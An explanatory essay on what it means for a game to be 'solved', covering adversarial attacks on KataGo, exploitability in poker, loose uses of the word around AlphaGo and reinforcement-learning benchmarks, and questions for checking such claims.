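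The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search increased from 4,096 to 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust, but that no practical amount of search can make it fully robust. The five positions that KataGo still got wrong after a billion visits support this.

The strongest defence of KataGo is that its ordinary opponents seldom create rings. People had been using it to play and analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the flaw before they did. Finding the flaw did not make KataGo's results against people and other programs any worse, so there is no reason to doubt that it is far stronger than any human in ordinary games.

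A program's rating reflects its average results against the opponents it has met, while its exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet. The 2022 KataGo network was rated near the top, but the adversary showed that it was also close to maximally exploitable. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still lose almost every game to a particular opponent.

### Exploitability in poker

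In some forms of poker, researchers can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly instead of looking for opponents that beat it. One is two-player limit hold'em, in which each player has two hidden cards, the players share five more, and bets have fixed sizes. Players cannot see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to bluff at random, and its guarantee is therefore an average over many hands.

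Once a player's strategy is fixed, a computer can calculate the opponent's best response. For every situation, it works out how likely each combination of the player's hidden cards is, then works backwards from the end of the hand to find the opponent's most profitable action. This gives the most that anyone can win against the strategy on average. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, few enough for this calculation.

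In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy for the game whose exploitability is just under 0.001 big blinds a hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) To decide whether this was close enough to zero, they imagined a person who knows the perfect counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies by about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime still varies by about

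5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds a hand.

To show with 95% confidence that the strategy was beatable, the person would need to win an average of about 1.64 times that, or 0.00105. The most they could expect to win is slightly less, so even a lifetime of perfect play would probably not be enough. Bowling and colleagues therefore called the game "essentially weakly solved". The word "essentially" is needed because the exploitability is tiny but not zero.

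No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far too large for the same calculation. In January 2017 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player version. This is strong evidence that it was better than they were, but nobody could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against it. That same year Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used a search that needed little computation to find lower bounds on this amount for other no-limit programs, and showed that they were far from perfect play. Wang and colleagues note that this search relies on poker-specific rules of thumb that do not carry over to Go.

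With KataGo's strategy fixed, finding the best way to beat it is a one-player problem, as it is in limit hold'em. But the game tree is far too large to search in full, and each KataGo reply requires a separate search. Researchers can therefore only train adversaries, each of which gives a lower bound on how much the best opponent could win. For limit hold'em, the best opponent's winnings can be calculated, giving the upper bound close to zero that is needed to claim a game is solved.

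Improving KataGo can remove the lower bound without making the program any less exploitable. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the adversary in the table won 27% of its games. That win rate alone gives no lower bound above 0, so the network's exploitability could be anywhere from 0 to 50 points.

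## How the word "solved" is used in public and in research

People have written that AlphaGo solved Go, sometimes in the same article that explains why no computer can search the whole game. Most of them were not claiming a proof. In writing about games and AI, "solved" can mean that someone has proved the result of a game under perfect play, that a program beats the best players, or that a program has reached a set score on a test. The claim that AlphaGo solved Go can therefore be true in the second sense but false in the first.

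### A solved game

Researchers who prove results about games use "solved" roughly as Allis defined it. Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* reports a proof that Othello is a draw with perfect play. Kharma and Schintke name the ko rule in their title, *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, because a game's proved value holds only for the rules used in the proof.

AlphaGo's developers also used the word in this sense. Silver and colleagues write that games in which both players see everything "may be solved" by computing the value of each position in the search tree, but that this is infeasible for chess and Go. They do not describe AlphaGo as a solution, and they say Go's optimal solution is so complex that approximating it directly with a neural network appears infeasible.

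*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also distinguishes superhuman play from solving a game. It describes AlphaZero as superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, but considers it unreasonable to expect a complete solution of chess or Go in the near future. It even counts Hex as not yet solved, although the winner is known from the strategy-stealing argument, which makes Hex ultra-weakly solved in Allis's terms.

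"Solved" also means different things for puzzles and games. In the university lecture slides *Game Tree Search, Learning Architectures*, Hoffmann explains that the solution of a one-player puzzle is a path from the start to the goal, whereas the solution of a two-player game has to answer every move the opponent could make.

### A solved challenge

On 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Physics Today's *Computer program challenges human champions in game of Go* summarised a report in Science. According to the article, one of the "great unsolved problems in AI", creating a program that can beat the best human players, might just have been solved. This is a claim about engineering, and it is cautious because AlphaGo had beaten the European champion but had not yet played Lee Sedol.

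Pacific Standard's *The Artificial Intelligence That Solved Go*, published the same day, has no such definition in its headline. The article reports that computers lack the power to run through all possible moves, and that AlphaGo searches a narrower pool of reasonable ones. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought it meant that the game itself had been solved. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* covered the same match with a headline that cannot be misread this way.

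Researchers also use the word loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, discusses the difficulty of "solving Computer Go" and mentions that position evaluation had helped in solving backgammon and chess. Nobody has proved what the result of perfect play in chess would be, so "solving" here must mean playing well.

DeepMind's public announcements mostly use "mastered" rather than "solved". In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis say that they are thrilled to have mastered Go and so achieved one of AI's grand challenges. The World Economic Forum's *Have we hit a major artificial intelligence milestone?* used "mastered" after only one of AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol. The word does not suggest a proof, but it has no agreed definition. In *From games to biology and beyond*, which looks back on ten years of AlphaGo, Hassabis (2026) says that DeepMind "cracked" the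 problem of predicting the structure of proteins, and describes AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a world champion.

The word "solved" was causing confusion before AlphaGo was public. In *Go and AI*, a forum thread from February 2015, Matthews reported that Hassabis had announced in a talk that Go would be a solved problem "in Artificial Intelligence terms" by about 2016. John Fairbairn replied, "I know all the words but have no idea what this means." He guessed that it could mean finding the true size of komi, rather than building a machine that beats everyone, and asked whether chess would then be solved tomorrow.

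Robert Jasiek, who researches Go theory, insisted that solving an AI problem meant knowing and explaining all correct solutions, not just beating the strongest human. Jasiek thought that even stating one correct solution would take about 400 years with the techniques of the time, and did not expect a program to become stronger than every human in 2016. Another member, Polama, listed Allis's three degrees and added a fourth, "Press Release Solved", for games that an AI can play well.

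AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol thirteen months after this exchange, so the announcement was roughly right as a forecast about engineering, but Go itself has still not been solved.

A second thread, *Lies Horrible Lies* (2015), began that November with a player who refused to believe that Go had already been solved. The player argued that the strongest programs were only at about the level of a 5-dan amateur, and that a jump from there to the top would be ridiculous. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui a month earlier, but DeepMind had not announced it. The player was right that Go was unsolved, but the argument was about playing strength, and the jump in strength was already under way.

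### A solved benchmark

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of common tasks, or environments, that researchers can use to compare their methods. In one of them, CartPole, the program pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top. It earns one point for each step the pole stays up, and each attempt lasts at most 200 steps.

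Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, wanted to measure how quickly a method learns as well as how good it eventually becomes. A simple way to measure learning speed is to count the attempts a program needs before its average score passes a threshold. They say they choose the threshold for each environment "in an ad-hoc way", for example by taking 90% of the best score of a very heavily trained program. The threshold was originally used to measure learning speed, with no claim that a program above it plays perfectly.

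Users of Gym called passing the mark "solving" the environment. The OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard* lists the average score that each environment requires over 100 consecutive attempts:

| Environment | Task | Average score needed |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | balance a pole on a cart | 195 out of 200 |
| LunarLander-v2 | land a spacecraft | 200 |
| BipedalWalker-v2 | walk on two legs | 300 |
| CarRacing-v0 | drive round a track | 900 |
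| Pendulum-v0 | swing a pendulum upright | none set |

The wiki describes Pendulum as "an unsolved environment", but this only means that it has no score threshold for being solved, so even a program that controlled the pendulum perfectly would not solve it in this sense.

A program can also reach a required average while failing some attempts. A CartPole program could drop the pole almost at once in two attempts out of 100, balance it for the full 200 steps in the other 98, and still count as having solved CartPole, because it would average at least 196. By contrast, a strategy that weakly solves a game must achieve at least the game's value every time, whatever the opponent does.

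The thresholds are conventions, and the documentation is not always consistent about them. In CartPole's longer version, an attempt lasts up to 500 steps. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, in the documentation for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, gives a threshold of 475. Another version of the page gives 500, the maximum, so a single dropped pole in 100 attempts would leave the environment unsolved.

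Passing the threshold need not involve any learning. One BipedalWalker entry solved the environment with no prior attempts because the user had written the control formula in advance. LunarLander entries took between 16 and almost 500,000 attempts. The scores can also be unreliable. One CarRacing entry shows an average of 901, just above the threshold, but that included artificial points meant only for training. The program scored 820 when another contributor tested it. Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* now describes the threshold in Gymnasium as the score at which a program has "learnt" the environment, which is closer to what it measures.

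Gym's first release also included Go, on 9×9 and 19×19 boards, with an opponent called Pachi, an open-source program that played at the level of a 2-dan amateur. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi without using any search. If someone had set the threshold for the 19×19 board at 80% wins, the network would have passed it. It would then have been correct, by the conventions of the field, to write that a program had solved Go, although the claim would have been about a single, fairly weak opponent.

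### Why the meanings run together

Much of the confusion comes from not saying what was solved. The 2017 survey referred to solving "Computer Go", a field of research. Without "Computer", the phrase refers to the game. Physics Today's sentence was clear because it stated the problem, but it was too long for a headline.

People can also easily mistake play they cannot fault for perfect play. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) describes a game in May 2017 in which AlphaGo played Black. After only 38 moves, the veteran champion Nie Weiping, who had come to comment on the game, declared, "Black has already won." His forecast may have been accurate, but it was a strong player's judgement about a position that nobody has solved. According to Hassabis, professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol for a mistake, though it later helped to decide the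 game. Since experts can misjudge moves in this way, their failure to find fault with a program does not prove that it plays perfectly.

According to the summary of *Google DeepMind AI Can Beat Humans at 'Go'* (Fitzpatrick, 2016), an article in Time, researchers claimed to have built "an unstoppable Go-bot". AlphaGo had already lost one of its 495 tournament games against other programs, and less than seven weeks after the article appeared it lost a game to Lee Sedol.

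Articles about AlphaGo often compare Go with the number of atoms in the universe. The World Economic Forum's article did so in 2016, as did Hassabis in 2026, with the figure of 10^170 positions. In their announcement, Silver and Hassabis wrote that Go's search space is more than a googol times larger than that of chess, and they compared the googol (10^100), rather than Go itself, with the number of atoms.

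AlphaGo does not catalogue every move, as David Silver explained (Fortune, 2016). Readers may think it worked through all the positions when they see the huge number of them followed by news of its victory. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero's speed at chess, a program would examine about 2.5 × 10^13 positions in ten years, or roughly one in every 10^157 legal Go positions.

The number of atoms in the universe is not a useful boundary for whether a game can be solved. Hoffmann estimates that there are about 10^82 atoms and 10^43 chess positions, yet chess is unsolved. FreeCell, a card game for one player, has about 10^67 positions but is much easier to solve than chess.

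Chess engines can consult endgame tablebases, so the number on a player's screen may be an estimate in one position and a proved result a few moves later, when seven pieces remain. Even programmers can find it hard to tell what counts as a solution. In a chess-programming forum thread, klx (2021), in *What exactly does "weakly" and "strongly" solved games mean*, had assumed that a table listing only wins, draws and losses could not complete a solution, because a player might hold a won position forever without making progress. Another member explained that in checkers, a search using the tables should be able to make progress. A third suggested "ultra-strongly solved" for knowing the shortest win, although researchers had already used that name for a strategy that does better against fallible opponents.

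The tables and the strength of engines made one false claim easy to believe. On 2 April 2012 the chess news site ChessBase published an April Fool's story about the King's Gambit, an old opening in which White offers a pawn on the second move. In the story, the programmer Vasik Rajlich had used about 300 processor cores, with access to an IBM cluster of 2,880 more, to show that Black can always force a win. Ten months later, esiegel (2013) repeated the claim in *Weekend Diversion* under the title "Chess is Almost Solved!", and afterwards added a disclaimer. The post introduced the claim with a history of computers beating Kasparov and everyone else, but those victories are no evidence that an opening with 31 or 32 pieces on the board has been worked out to the end.

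Poker players study with commercial programs called solvers, which compute strategies that are hard to exploit, usually for a simplified version of a single hand. The name is reasonable because these programs approximate a solution with a small, measurable error, but someone who knows the word from poker may assume that a Go engine is a solver too. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Tic-Tac-Toe, 1952; Checkers, 1994; Chess, 1997; Go, 2016* (2016) recalled that two-player Texas hold'em had been solved, "or whatever term you would use" for a game with chance in it, but the result covered only the limit version.

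The title of that thread follows the list of milestones in DeepMind's announcement and adds Go. Tic-tac-toe and checkers now have proved values, while chess and Go do not. The date given for checkers is the year Chinook won the championship, thirteen years before the proof. Someone who knows that tic-tac-toe and checkers are solved could reasonably but wrongly assume that chess and Go are too.

### Inferences that fail

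Go is not solved, but some people believe it is and conclude that the engine cannot be wrong. That would not follow even if Go were solved, because a proof about a game makes a program perfect only if the program plays by that proof. Connect Four has been solved since 1988, yet the AlphaZero-style program that Kong and colleagues trained still made errors that changed the result. Anyone relying on an engine's move in a solved game needs to know whether it comes from the solution or from the engine's own evaluation.

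It is also wrong to conclude that nothing is left to discover in Go. The World of Chinese reports that some people later said Nie had come to Ke Jie's match to sound the game's death knell. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017), published at the end of the same event, instead presented AlphaGo as a tool that had inspired players to try new strategies. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Learning to Play* also reports that players are taking inspiration from AlphaGo's games and trying to learn from its unusual moves. Later changes to KataGo's opening books show that the engines had more to discover too.

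A weak solution would still leave things to discover about a game, because it need not contain the best answer to an opponent's mistake. Takizawa developed semi-strong solutions after the Othello proof to supply those answers.

People who know the formal definition can make the opposite error and conclude that AlphaGo achieved little because Go is unsolved. *Dissecting “super-human performance” of AlphaGo*, by the programmer hyu2000, uses game theory to examine what the program has really achieved in terms of Go. It is a fair question, but a program can achieve a lot in Go without solving it. Silver and colleagues report that earlier programs had reached only strong amateur play, and that many people thought a good evaluation function for Go was intractable. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four free moves at the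 start, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

In 1996, Chinook could outplay every human, eleven years before checkers was solved. It would have been wrong to dismiss the program because the proof did not yet exist.

Some people also conclude that a program that has mastered Go must be intelligent in general. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on comparisons between people and AI in games, cites an article that described the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero as an AI becoming "smart and self-aware". Neither a match record nor a proof about Go would be evidence of self-awareness.

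### Where the loose usage does no harm

Specialists can usually tell from context what "solved" means. When a reinforcement learning researcher reports solving CartPole in 200 attempts, colleagues understand that the program's score passed a set threshold, and they do not expect a proof. In a paper on game solving, "solved" on its own means that there is a proof, and the abstract normally states which board was solved and to what degree. In ordinary English, people can also solve the problem of building something, and in that sense the engineers who built a champion Go program solved a problem that researchers had worked on for decades.

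A proof for Go on the full board is so far out of reach that people who know the field will read "solved" as a remark about playing strength. The word is more likely to mislead when a proof is possible but missing. When Aja Huang announced that 7×7 Go was weakly solved, experts had to ask whether there was a program behind the claim, because there could have been one. Samuel's single win at checkers in 1963 grew into a claim that the game was solved, which was not absurd for a game of that size.

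The safeguard fails when a phrase reaches readers outside the field where everyone understands it. AI researchers would probably have understood Hassabis's qualification "in Artificial Intelligence terms", but the Go players who read it on a forum did not, even though several of them knew the formal definitions. Polama's version of those definitions wrongly described a weak solution as one that might do worse than it should if the opponent makes a mistake. A weak solution may fail to gain from a mistake, but it never gets less than the game's value.

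### Four questions for any claim

To check a claim that a game is solved, a reader can ask who solved it, in which sense, on what board, under what rules, and with what proof. The table applies these questions to some of the claims above and to two from earlier work.

| Claim | Solved by | Sense | Board and rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Othello is Solved* | Takizawa, 2023 | game | 8×8, standard rules | exhaustive search, with public code and results |
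| 5×6 Go is worth 4 points | Kharma and Schintke, 2026 | game | 5×6, positional superko | two exhaustive searches, with public code |
| 7×7 Go is weakly solved | Li Zhe, 2015 | game | 7×7, Japanese rules | human analysis, no proof |
| AI "That Solved Go" | DeepMind, as reported by Pacific Standard | challenge | 19×19, normal komi | a 5–0 match against Fan Hui |
| CartPole-v0 is solved | any program that reaches the score | benchmark | 200 steps per attempt | an average of 195 over 100 attempts |

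The King's Gambit story named a programmer, a position and an impressive amount of hardware, and it plainly claimed a result about the game. It would have failed at the last question, though, because it could not provide a record of how Black answers every white move, or a program that anyone could run to check.
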